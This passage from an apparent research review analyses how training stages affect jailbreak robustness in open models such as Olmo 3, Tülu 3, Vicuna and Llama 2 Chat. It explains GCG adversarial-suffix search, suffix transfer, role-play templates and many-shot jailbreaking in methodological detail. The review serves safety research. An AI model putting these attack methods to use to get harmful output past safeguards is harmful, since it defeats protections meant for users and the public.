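Think has higher unsafe rates than Instruct at every matching stage. On the same requests, the final Think model's unsafe rate was 3.7 points higher than the final Instruct model's on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points higher on AILuminate, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. Some of this difference may come from reasoning before answering rather than from training. Users can switch reasoning on or off in Qwen3 models without changing the weights, and in the same study switching it on raised the unsafe rate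 by 1.7 to 9.1 points, depending on model size. The smallest increase was for the 8B model, the closest in size to Olmo 3 7B, and it was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The unsafe rates of the five RL-Zero models on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% to 55.7%, so reinforcement learning has no single effect on safety. The effect depends on the tasks and rewards, but it is harder to determine what each objective changed.

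The researchers recorded an answer from every Olmo 3 model to every request, so missing answers don't directly explain the spread. But their scoring rules count an empty output as a safe answer, so some of the recorded answers may be empty.

Incoherent or useless answers are a more serious possibility, especially for the instruction-following model, which has the lowest rate of the five, at 10.3%. It might be refusing, or it might be producing well-formed but useless text, since rewards for precise instruction-following check only the form of a reply. Fulfilment is also low, at 18.1%, but the fulfilment judge would fail both refusals and useless answers. The published results don't separate the two.

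However, incoherence doesn't always lower the unsafe rate. In another test, the researchers raised the sampling temperature of the Instruct SFT model until its output became incoherent. SORRY-Bench's judge then found that the model fulfilled none of the requests, but Haiku still marked 5.7% of the answers unsafe, compared with 3.9% under greedy decoding in the same set of runs. Apparently, Haiku can mark rambling about a harmful subject as unsafe even when SORRY-Bench's judge doesn't count it as fulfilling the request.

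For the general model, the opposite question is whether it became less cautious than the base model or only better at answering. If reinforcement learning teaches a rambling base model to give complete answers to all kinds of requests, and nothing in the training rewards refusal, the unsafe rate will rise even though the model had little caution to begin with. The rise in fulfilment from 55.4% to 89.0% fits this explanation well.

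Whether the general model is really worse than the base model depends on the judge. In a supplementary comparison with a different protocol, the researchers had three judges score the same three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Haiku | GPT | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| RL-Zero, general | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 46% | 41% | 20% |

Only Haiku rates the general model as more unsafe than the base. The three judges each rank these checkpoints differently, although the researchers report checkpoint-level rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between judges. In 134 of the 246 disagreements they examined, only Haiku rated the answer unsafe, often for borderline explanations or long discussions of a harmful topic. Haiku's higher rating may therefore only reflect that the general model writes more on such topics. However, Opus declined to score some of the most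 sensitive material, and the researchers dropped those answers, which could have lowered its rates. SORRY-Bench's own judge agrees with Haiku. The rise above the base model is plausible but not established.

Mathematics training seems to have had little effect on how often the base model answers unsafely. After training, its unsafe rate is 3.9 points lower on SORRY-Bench and 3.8 points higher on AILuminate. This is roughly what one would expect if the reward covered only mathematics and the model's response to harmful requests drifted a little. However, the switch from a completion format to a chat template could be hiding a real change in either direction.

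### Plain requests and jailbreaks in Tülu 3

The twelve-checkpoint study also tested 20 ways of rewording the SORRY-Bench requests, but only on models other than Olmo 3. The best published figures for jailbreak prompts at successive training stages are in the Tülu 3 report, where Lambert and colleagues give safety scores on each benchmark for the SFT, DPO and final RLVR models.

Their benchmarks include HarmBench, which has 321 plain harmful requests, and Do-Anything-Now, which has 300 prompts that place HarmBench requests inside jailbreak templates and is named after a well-known role-play jailbreak. The difference between the two failure rates is close to ΔASR, although the two sets don't contain exactly the same requests. A third benchmark, JailbreakTrigger, has 400 prompts based on 13 attack methods. For all three benchmarks, the WildGuard classifier is used to classify whether the model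 refused. The table converts the published refusal scores into the share of requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model | HarmBench (plain) | Do-Anything-Now | JailbreakTrigger | Do-Anything-Now minus HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, SFT | 1.6% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 10.1 points |
| 8B, DPO | 5.6% | 30.3% | 13.0% | 24.7 points |
| 8B, final | 5.3% | 38.0% | 14.5% | 32.7 points |
| 70B, SFT | 1.2% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 5.1 points |
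| 70B, DPO | 2.2% | 31.0% | 13.0% | 28.8 points |
| 70B, final | 2.2% | 32.3% | 13.3% | 30.1 points |

In Tülu 3, as in Olmo 3, unsafe answers to plain requests rise only slightly after SFT, by 4 points for the 8B model and 1 point for the 70B. The rise on jailbreak prompts is far larger. The 70B model failed to refuse 6.3% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts after SFT and 31.0% after DPO. It still refused nearly all the plain requests, so anyone who tested only those would have concluded that DPO did almost no harm.

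RLVR changed the scores much less. The 8B model lost another 7.7 points on Do-Anything-Now, but that is 23 prompts out of 300, and the 70B model lost only 1.3 points. For the 405B model, Lambert and colleagues report only the average over all six safety benchmarks, which fell from 87.7 after SFT to 85.5 after DPO, then rose to 86.7 after RLVR.

The rise under attack might be exaggerated. If DPO made the model's refusals longer or more playful, WildGuard may have misclassified more of them as compliance, its usual error on jailbreak prompts. Some of the real non-refusals may also have been harmless. Such errors are unlikely to account for a fivefold increase in the 70B model, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

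The remaining benchmarks are harder to interpret because they mix different kinds of prompt. WildGuardTest contains 55% plain and 45% adversarial prompts, and the 8B model's score on it fell only from 99.2 to 98.5 between SFT and the final version. Its score on WildJailbreakTest, which contains mostly adversarial harmful requests and some harmless ones, fell from 86.7 to 78.8. The Tülu 3 training data includes related collections for both tests, from which Lambert and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with the tests. Resistance therefore declined less on attacks that resembled the safety data than on Do-Anything-Now, as one would expect if gaps in the data caused the decline. But it still declined somewhat on the familiar kinds of attack, which gaps alone do not easily explain.

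### Why jailbreak resistance might fall at DPO

A shortage of safety prompts is unlikely to be the reason. The three safety collections supply about 15% of the prompts in the Tülu 3 preference pool, compared with 12% at SFT. But a judge with no harmlessness criterion might well rate a refusal highest when a prompt asks plainly for burglary instructions, yet rate a lively in-character answer highest when the same request is part of a role-play.

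Helpfulness is the other candidate, and the Tülu 3 report includes two measures of it. AlpacaEval 2 gives the share of a model's answers that an automatic judge prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. IFEval checks whether the model followed precise instructions, such as how many paragraphs to write.

| Change | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Do-Anything-Now prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 12.4 to 33.5 | 72.8 to 81.1 | 88.3% to 69.7% |
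| Tülu 3 70B, SFT to DPO | 26.3 to 49.6 | 82.1 to 82.6 | 93.7% to 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Nemotron | 33.4 to 66.1 | 88.0 to 79.9 | 80.0% to 36.3% |

NVIDIA made Nemotron by training Meta's finished chat model further, so it is a separate example of how later training can affect a model that already refuses harmful requests. Nemotron refused slightly more of the plain HarmBench requests than Meta's model (84.4% against 80.6%) but less than half as many of the jailbreak prompts. In all three rows, the model became much better at writing answers that a judge likes and much worse at resisting role-play. The model's ability to follow instructions precisely improved in the first row, did not change in the second and declined in the third, so it can't be what these cases have in common.

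If helpfulness is the cause, the relevant kind is probably a general readiness to give satisfying answers. This fits one of the SFT experiments by Lambert and colleagues, in which removing 100,000 conversations with real users from the 8B model's training data lowered its AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 7.5 and raised its average safety score from 93.1 to 95.2. But there are only a handful of these comparisons, and the 405B model fits the pattern poorly, since DPO raised its AlpacaEval score by 19 points but lowered its average safety score by only about 2 points.

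A model may also refuse less often because it has stopped refusing indiscriminately. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that use alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The 8B model's accuracy on it rose from 90.4% after SFT to 92.4% after DPO, while its refusals fell on every purely harmful benchmark. This suggests that the SFT model had been refusing some harmless requests and that DPO corrected part of that. The correction looks reasonable for plain requests, but it can hardly justify the drop in refusals on Do-Anything-Now, where every prompt contains a harmful request.

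### Limits of released checkpoints

The prompts change along with the objective between SFT and DPO, and some answers now come from the model itself. DPO also always follows SFT in these recipes, so another round of SFT on mostly harmless requests might have caused the same loss of resistance. Only controlled experiments that change the objective while holding the data fixed can separate these possibilities.

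Each stage is also a single training run that the developers picked. Lambert and colleagues trained their 70B SFT model with three random seeds, got average scores across all skills of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and kept the best. They don't report how much safety alone varied between seeds. They also consulted all six safety benchmarks while designing the recipe and had no unseen safety test. Both sets of requests behind the Olmo 3 figures were public before the models came out, and a model trained on the original wording might refuse it more readily than a new request of the same kind.

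Ettinger and colleagues also publish safety tables for the SFT, DPO and final versions of both Olmo 3 7B branches. They use the Tülu 3 benchmarks and four more, but sample answers at a temperature of 0.7, whereas the Tülu 3 tests used greedy decoding. Like the Tülu 3 tables, theirs begin at SFT. The only base model in any of these comparisons is Olmo 3 Base, which the twelve-checkpoint study tested only with plain requests. The data therefore don't show whether an attack already steers a base model towards harmful text or starts to work only after SFT.

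## Adversarial suffixes on imitation-trained and preference-trained chat models

In Tülu 3, preference training weakened resistance to role-play attacks. Adversarial suffixes seem to show the opposite pattern, working best on chat models that had only fine-tuning and worst on those that also had preference training. But most of the evidence comes from finished models with different training histories, so preference training is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

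### What the search optimises

Most work on suffixes uses greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. A program starts with a suffix, usually of 20 tokens, and changes those tokens until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing, with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to break into a locked house". To do this, it minimises a loss:

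L(s) = −log p(t | x, s) = −[ log p(t₁ | x, s) + log p(t₂ | x, s, t₁) + … + log p(tₕ | x, s, t₁, …, tₕ₋₁) ]

Here s is the suffix, the only part of the input that the program may change, and x is the rest of the input, which includes the request, any system message and the markers of the chat template. The target t is the chosen opening, made up of the tokens t₁ to tₕ, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given everything before it. The loss is zero if the model is certain to write the opening, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. To find one suffix for many requests, the program adds up their losses, each calculated with that request's own opening. It can also add up losses across several models.

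Zou and colleagues chose as their target an opening that repeats the request because it avoids the problems with two alternatives. A complete harmful answer would fit only one request and could be written in many other ways. The single word "Sure" would be too easy, because a suffix could produce it by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG uses the model's gradient to estimate how much each single-token swap would lower the loss. It then computes the exact loss for a sample of the promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, so a suffix threatens a closed model only if it transfers, meaning it also works on models other than the one used to find it.

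The loss covers only the opening of the response, so the attack, like prefix injection, relies on the model to continue as it began. This failed in one example from Meade and colleagues, where the request was for help with shoplifting and a suffix led the open chat model Starling to begin with "Sure" but then offer tips on preventing theft in a shop.

Adversarial suffixes look like gibberish, but models sometimes follow parts of them as instructions. The suffix in the Starling example contained the name of a language, and the model said its guide would be in that language. Another suffix contained the name of a film character, and Gemma 7B, a chat model from Google, answered harmful requests in that character's style of speech. These are only two sample outputs, but they suggest that some suffixes work partly as instructions. If so, those suffixes would depend on helpfulness training as well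 as on the model's tendency to continue text.

### Why the attack is uninformative on a base model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.001% and a suffix raises it to 60%. The loss falls from 11.5 to 0.5, and the suffix has overcome a strong tendency to refuse. A base model might give the same opening a probability of 2% without a suffix, because agreement is one of many things that can follow a request in ordinary text. Raising that to 60% lowers the loss from 3.9 to 0.5. The search succeeds here too, but this shows only that 20 well-chosen tokens can steer a text predictor.

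Some base models refuse a fair share of plain requests, so a suffix might remove refusals from them too. But neither Zou and colleagues nor Meade and colleagues ran the search on a base model. The nearest case is Lima-7B, which Meade and colleagues fine-tuned on a small set of example answers that taught it very little refusal. Without any suffix, it gave harmful answers to 76% of the requests they tested from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues compiled. No attack could therefore raise its ASR by more than 24 percentage points.

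Zou and colleagues also tried their suffixes on Pythia 12B and got an attack success rate of nearly 100%. Asking the model to start its answer with "Sure, here's" worked about as well, so the suffix search added almost nothing. They don't say whether they used the pretrained release or a chat-tuned version.

### Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat under direct attack

The debate began with a comparison of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. Vicuna's developers trained it by imitation, fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama base models on ChatGPT's answers. Meta made Llama 2 Chat with SFT and RLHF, and used both stages to train for safety. Zou and colleagues attacked the 7B version of each with suffixes they had found by searching on that same model.

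| Test | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, a separate suffix for each request | 99% | 56% |
| GCG, one suffix for 25 requests, tested on those requests | 100% | 88% |
| The same GCG suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt, an older search method, one suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 35% |

Llama 2 Chat was harder to break in every test, but the size of the difference depended on the search method. The gap on new requests was 63 points with AutoPrompt and 14 with GCG, so most of Llama 2 Chat's apparent robustness under AutoPrompt was due to the weakness of that method.

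Luck may partly explain the odd result that one suffix for 25 requests did better on Llama 2 Chat than suffixes tailored to single requests. When Meade and colleagues repeated the shared-suffix test with three suffixes per model, the suffixes for Llama 2 Chat succeeded on 50.0% of the original requests on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the best one reached 84.6%. For Vicuna, the average was 88.5% and the standard deviation 13.3 points. The original paper's 88% for Llama 2 Chat was therefore probably lucky. An attacker can keep the best of several suffixes, so the maximum is a fair measure of risk, but the average is a better measure of how hard the model is to attack.

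The repeat also makes the comparison cleaner because Meade and colleagues used Vicuna 1.5, which was built from the Llama 2 base model, as was Llama 2 Chat. The difference in robustness must therefore have arisen after pretraining, or from the prompts that the researchers placed around each request.

### Transfer across thirteen models

Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco, another fine-tuned chat model, also worked on closed models. The better of two suffixes found on Vicuna alone broke GPT-3.5 on 34.3% of requests. They also tried several suffixes on each request, including some found on Vicuna and Guanaco together, and counted a success if any of them worked. By that measure, the success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Many readers concluded that a suffix found on one model would usually work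 on others.

Meade and colleagues tested that belief on 13 open models. They say only six of these had preference training for safety (two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two sizes of Gemma and two versions of Starling). They searched for suffixes three times on each of three sets of source models (Vicuna 7B, both Vicuna sizes, and both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco). Every search used the same 25 requests and could run for up to 24 hours. They chose these requests from a more varied selection of AdvBench because 25 of the original requests mention bombs.

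They then tested each suffix on the same 25 requests, so each request accounts for 4 percentage points of ASR, and averaged ΔASR over the three suffixes. They used Llama-Guard, a classifier from Meta, to judge whether each answer was harmful. Llama-Guard can mark toxic language as harmful even when it is unrelated to the request, so these figures don't measure whether an answer was useful.

The table gives the transfer results and two factors that might affect them: how often each model answered the 25 requests harmfully without a suffix, and whether the system message Meade and colleagues used for that model included an instruction to answer safely.

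| Target model | Preference training for safety | System message asks for safe answers | Harmful answers without a suffix | Transfer of the suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B | Yes | Yes | 0%, 0% | Mean ΔASR close to zero |
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | Yes | No system message | 8%, 0% | Mean ΔASR close to zero |
| Starling 7B, α and β | Yes | Yes | 0%, 0% | Mean ΔASR close to zero |
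| OpenChat 3.5 7B | No | Yes | 0% | Resists, unlike most models without preference training |
| MPT 7B Chat | No | No | 12% | Some, from two of the three source sets |
| Koala 7B | No | No | 32% | Some, from the two sets with only Vicuna |
| Guanaco, 7B and 13B | No | No | 16%, 8% | Inconsistent; some on the 7B from the sets with only Vicuna |
| Vicuna, 7B and 13B | No | No | 8%, 0% | Among the source models |

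The suffixes failed to transfer to any of the six preference-trained models, whichever source set they came from. They transferred inconsistently to the other models, so the original claim was too broad even for fine-tuned models. Meade and colleagues also ran two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, on Vicuna. The resulting suffixes also transferred inconsistently and did especially badly on the preference-trained models.

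Suffixes found by Meade and colleagues failed on Llama 2 7B Chat even when the search was short. Their longer searches, which averaged about 1,730 steps, might have hurt transfer. Zou and colleagues, who stopped after 500 steps, had found that transfer to closed models improved in the first half of a search and then began to decline, as if the suffix were becoming too specialised for the source models. Meade and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with 500 steps, the original phrase list as judge and 388 new requests, and kept the best of three suffixes from the Vicuna and Guanaco set. The ASR was 0.0% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 87.6% on MPT, neither of which was a source model. On the source models, it was 94.6% for Guanaco 7B, 91.0% for Vicuna 7B and 83.2% for Vicuna 13B.

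This supports both papers. The suffixes transfer to MPT, roughly as Zou and colleagues reported, and the lack of transfer to Llama 2 Chat doesn't depend on the longer search or the stricter judge. The original paper's abstract lists Llama 2 Chat among the models its suffixes broke, but Meade and colleagues point out that the paper gives no transfer rate for it.

Searching for suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves hardly improved transfer between them. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes from each of the six models on the other five, and ΔASR was zero in 23 of the 30 pairings. Suffixes did not transfer even between the two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The largest gain was between the two Starling models, where suffixes found on one raised the other's ASR by 48 points, but there was no gain in the reverse direction. The next largest was 13.3 points, between the two Gemma models, also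 in only one direction.

### A model that learned its refusals from Llama 2 Chat

Vicuna and Koala gave harmful answers to an average of 12% and 20% of plain requests, respectively, across five sets. Their weakness to suffixes could therefore be one symptom of weak safety training. Meade and colleagues built a model that tests this, DistilLlama2-7B, by training the Llama 2 7B base model for one pass on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, with the answers replaced by ones from Llama 2 7B Chat. DistilLlama2-7B has the same pretrained model, chat template and system message as Llama 2 7B Chat.

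Without an attack, it was almost as safe as its teacher. It gave one harmful answer to the 443 requests in the five sets. The average of its harmful-answer rates on the five sets was 0.20%, compared with 0.00% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 1.02% for the preference-trained Starling β.

When Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on DistilLlama2, its ASR rose sharply within the first few steps. By step 100, ΔASR had reached 40 points or more on this imitation-trained model but was still zero on its teacher. The attack also succeeded early on two other fine-tuned models that rarely gave harmful answers to plain requests. The average rate was 2.1% for Saferpaca, whose training data mixed about 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general ones, and 4.8% for SelfAlign, which was trained on answers a base model had written under a short list of human rules.

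The suffixes also worked on requests that the search had not used. On DistilLlama2, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Koala, ΔASR was higher for 25 unseen AdvBench requests than for the 25 in the search, and the suffixes also worked on requests for hate speech, which the search had not included. ΔASR was much lower on Q-Harm, one of the five sets. Q-Harm includes at least one harmless question, about which country the Dutch live in, so its contents may partly explain the lower figure. Overall, the suffixes seem to switch off refusal in general rather than only for particular requests.

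DistilLlama2 is the most informative model in the study because it rules out several explanations for Llama 2 Chat's resistance to suffixes. It has the same pretraining, template and system message as Llama 2 Chat, and it learned to refuse nearly all plain requests by imitating that model, but it did not learn to resist suffixes.

One possible reason is that the student is trained on the teacher's answers but not on the probabilities the teacher assigned to other answers. Training on a refusal makes the refusal likely, but it doesn't specify how unlikely every other opening should be. If Llama 2 Chat gives "Sure, here is" a probability of one in a billion and the student gives it one in a thousand, both will refuse under greedy decoding, but the search has to raise that probability by much less on the student. This explanation is speculative, but comparing the two models' losses before the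 search begins would be a simple check.

### Did preference training cause the resistance?

Meade and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse but does little to make it robust, while most preference-trained models are fairly robust. They don't claim that preference training fully explains the difference, and they name data and scale as other possible causes. There are also several reasons in their results to treat the conclusion with caution.

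OpenChat resists transferred suffixes, though it reportedly had no preference training for safety. Starling's developers started from OpenChat 3.5 and added preference training. If OpenChat already resisted them, Starling's resistance to transferred suffixes can't be attributed to the added training. OpenChat and Starling, two of the six robust models, are therefore much weaker evidence for a protective effect of preference training than they first appear.

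System messages may also explain some of the differences in resistance. Llama 2 Chat, Starling and OpenChat all received Meta's system message, an instruction to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna, Guanaco, MPT and Koala received messages that mention only qualities such as helpfulness, politeness or honesty. Among the models with a system message, Meta's message separates resistant models from vulnerable ones better than preference training does, because OpenChat resisted without preference training. But the message can't be the full explanation either. Gemma had no system message and still resisted, while Saferpaca was trained with Meta's message and was still vulnerable to transferred suffixes. Running each model with and without the message would show how much it contributes.

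GPT-3.5 is also a problem for the hypothesis, because OpenAI trained it with RLHF and that alone didn't protect it. It was the closed model that broke most often, and Meade and colleagues also got suffixes to transfer to it. Zou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's suffixes work on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Suffixes don't always transfer between models related in this way, though the relationship may still matter for Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues included DistilLlama2, which was distilled from Llama 2 Chat, among 21 sets of source models, and even the best set produced almost no transfer to Llama 2 7B Chat. It's hard to say why GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5, because a closed service may also have filters or updates that outsiders can't see.

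The models differed in safety data as well as training method. Several of the preference-trained models had undergone extensive human red-teaming, which probably gave their developers many examples of adversarial requests. DistilLlama2's training prompts came from ordinary users, and Llama 2 Chat's answers to them may have included few refusals of attack-like requests. DistilLlama2 therefore shows that copying a safe model's answers to everyday prompts isn't enough, but not that SFT on good adversarial data would fail. The study's only comparison of SFT and DPO on the same data used a small 1.3B model, and the DPO version broke about as quickly as the SFT version.

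The difference in susceptibility between Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat is unlikely to come from whether their training data included GCG suffixes. Meta released Llama 2 before Zou and colleagues attacked it, so its safety data is very unlikely to have included them. Its limited resistance must have come from other training. Gemma and Starling came out after the attack became well known, so their developers could have trained on such suffixes.

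Finally, a low ΔASR under direct attack may only mean that the search failed. Many of the searches on preference-trained models had still found nothing after 24 hours, including two of the three on Llama 2 13B Chat. Its mean ΔASR of 4.0 points therefore comes from a single suffix that broke three requests out of 25. The other preference-trained models did worse:

| Model, attacked directly | Mean ΔASR |
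|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 50.7 points |
| Gemma 7B | 44.0 points |
| Starling α | 40.0 points |
| Starling β | 32.0 points |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 29.3 points |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 4.0 points |

Meade and colleagues note that most suffixes in their study gained about 50 points or less, even on the model used to find them. By that standard, Gemma 2B was not robust at all. When they compared fine-tuned with preference-trained models, their main preference-trained examples were Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling β, both from the lower half of this table. Including Gemma would have made the comparison look less clear-cut.

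Later attacks support the idea that some of the resistance came from earlier attacks failing to find prompts that would have worked. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) collects GCG success rates from earlier evaluations on 7B and 8B chat models: 90.2% on Vicuna, 80.5% on Qwen, 78.0% on Baichuan 2, 43.9% on Llama 2 and 9.0% on Llama 3. Baichuan 2 had RLHF too, so preference-trained models can differ widely in how often GCG succeeds. The paper's own attack, which allows several attempts per request, reached 90.2% on Llama 2, 92.7% on Llama 3 and 100% on Vicuna. GCG's success rate was about ten times as high on Vicuna as on Llama 3, but the stronger attack's was only slightly higher.

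The remaining difference is how much effort an attack takes. Suffixes for Llama 2 Chat exist, but they are harder to find than suffixes for Vicuna or DistilLlama2, and they rarely work on other models. A defence that multiplies the effort of an attack is still worth having. But we can't tell from comparing finished models how much of the difference is due to preference training and how much to the safety data that came with it.

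### Transfer between newer models

More recent tests suggest that transfer depends heavily on how closely related two models are. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to create attacks on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, counting only cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. Roughly a quarter to a third of these attacks still worked on other Qwen3 models. On the much larger Qwen3-235B, the rate was 24.4% for attacks made for a single task and 29.6% for attacks meant to work across tasks. Both rates were below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they were 1.9% and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

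These attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task, so the model may not have had to overcome a refusal. The low rates on GPT-5 and Claude also don't isolate the effect of preference training, because those models differ from Qwen in almost every other way. The result only partly fits the poor transfer from Vicuna to Llama 2 Chat, because those two models share a base, which evidently isn't enough for attacks to transfer well.

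A little further training can stop almost all transfer. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that trains a small set of added weights to mislead suffix searches. Suffixes found on the original model almost never worked on the defended one, or the other way round. A model can therefore become almost immune to another model's suffixes even when both share the same base, though the developers designed this training to disrupt the search, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect. In the same study, suffixes found on Llama 3 8B transferred to other architectures better than those from the other two open models. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that suffixes from preference-trained models hardly transfer, and suggests that the finding may not hold for every such model.

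*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the cause of transfer in the model's activations. A suffix was more likely to work on new requests if it pushed the activations further away from the refusal direction, and less likely to work on requests whose activations lay strongly along that direction before the suffix was added. In both models tested, rewording requests to change how strongly they triggered the refusal direction changed the suffixes' success as predicted. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it may explain why a suffix found on 25 requests works on so many others. The explanation is weaker for transfer between models, since the same measures had no statistically significant effect for suffixes carried from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

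## Examples placed in the prompt, from pretrained to preference-trained models

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, it will translate the next English word without instructions or any change to its weights. Pretraining alone is enough to produce this ability. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch to predict the next token of synthetic sequences, and the models with at least three layers learned to use examples.

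An attacker can exploit this skill by placing invented examples of compliance before a harmful request. Of the attacks that change only the text, this is the clearest candidate for the continuation hypothesis, because it only gives the model a pattern to extend, without the instructions used in prefix injection and role-play. If the hypothesis is right, examples should already steer a base model, and later training should make the attack harder without removing the skill behind it.

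### Base models follow good and bad examples

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, sent 240 harmful requests to five base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first sent each request with only a label for the query and one for the answer. They then added three plain examples, with answers written by an older OpenAI model, and after that a set of harmful examples they had written by hand to be more detailed and varied. For comparison, they also used URIAL, a fixed prompt of good assistant answers that other researchers had designed to make base models behave like chat models.

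GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, factuality, depth and detail, and the paper treats the average as a measure of risk. The handwritten examples raised that average from between 2.2 and 3.1 to between 3.8 and 4.3. Answers produced with these examples also scored higher than those from chat models that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful data. But the average is a poor measure of risk, because a clear and truthful refusal scores high on clarity and factuality. Relevance comes closest to measuring compliance, because it rates how well the answer obeys the malicious request. With URIAL, Llama 2 70B scored only 1.22 for relevance but averaged 3.29, slightly more than without examples.

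| Base model | Relevance, no examples | URIAL | Three plain examples | Handwritten harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.93 | 2.52 | 4.57 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.70 | 1.32 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.55 | 1.22 | 4.72 | 4.22 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 3.05 | 2.57 | 4.51 | 4.41 |
| InternLM 7B | 3.25 | 3.02 | 4.34 | 4.30 |

The plain examples did slightly better on relevance than the handwritten ones, but the handwritten ones improved the quality of the answers. For Llama 2 7B, the score for detail rose from 2.55 with plain examples to 3.52 with handwritten ones. When Wang and colleagues made the handwritten examples simpler, less uniform in style or less varied in subject, relevance changed by at most 0.05 points. Scores for the two smaller Llama models levelled off at three examples. It apparently takes very little to make a base model comply, and most of the attacker's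 effort goes into getting a useful answer.

That fits the continuation hypothesis, but the test was easy because the base models already scored between 3 and 4 for relevance without examples, so there was little resistance to overcome. Wang and colleagues also didn't try the same examples on the chat versions of these models, so their results can't show how the attack's effect changes with training.

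The URIAL column is at least as informative as the harmful ones because its examples push the same models in the opposite direction. An, Kim and Kim (2024) studied how this works in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. Their version of URIAL has four requests with answers, including one unsafe request with a refusal. They deleted the requests and gave only the answers to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On 1,000 test instructions, some of them unsafe, GPT-4 rated the models' answers about as highly as with the full prompt and much more highly than with no examples.

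So the base models could identify which requests to refuse without seeing any request paired with a refusal. But they did have a refusal to imitate, and Llama 3.1 8B already refuses many harmful requests without examples, so the experiment doesn't show that helpful answers alone make a model refuse harmful requests.

An and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned base models on answers alone. When they added 100 to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers, the models refused unsafe requests far more often, and nearly as often as models trained on both requests and answers. The refusals included an explanation of the rule behind them, which must have made it easier for the models to connect them with the right requests.

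### Many-shot jailbreaking

Chat models need more examples than pretrained models before they comply with harmful requests. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used a model without safety training to write hundreds of harmful questions and answers. They shuffled these into one long fictitious dialogue and put the real request at the end. On several kinds of harmful request, the attack failed against Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answer yes-or-no personality questions as a psychopath would.

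To compare models more finely, Anil and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give one particular harmful answer. This measure picks up changes even when the answer is still too unlikely to appear in a sample. They found that it follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is the same kind of loss that suffix searches minimise, averaged over many requests. C sets how high the loss starts, α sets how fast it falls as examples are added, and K is a floor that it never gets below. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

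log(loss) = log C − α · log n

The intercept, log C, reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start. The exponent α gives the steepness of the line, and so how fast the model learns from the examples.

The table uses invented numbers to show why the difference matters. It assumes that K is zero and that the harmful answer is a single word, so that the answer's probability is easy to interpret. It lists this probability for one model, for the same model after training that doubles C, and for the same model after training that halves α instead.

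| Examples in the prompt | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling C makes the harmful answer about 3,000 times less likely with one example, which would look like a large improvement in an ordinary safety test. But an attacker can undo it by using four times as many examples. Halving α doesn't change the likelihood with one example, but it raises the number of examples the attacker needs for a 61% chance of the harmful answer from 256 to 65,536. If α were zero, adding examples would not make the harmful answer more likely.

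### What SFT and reinforcement learning changed

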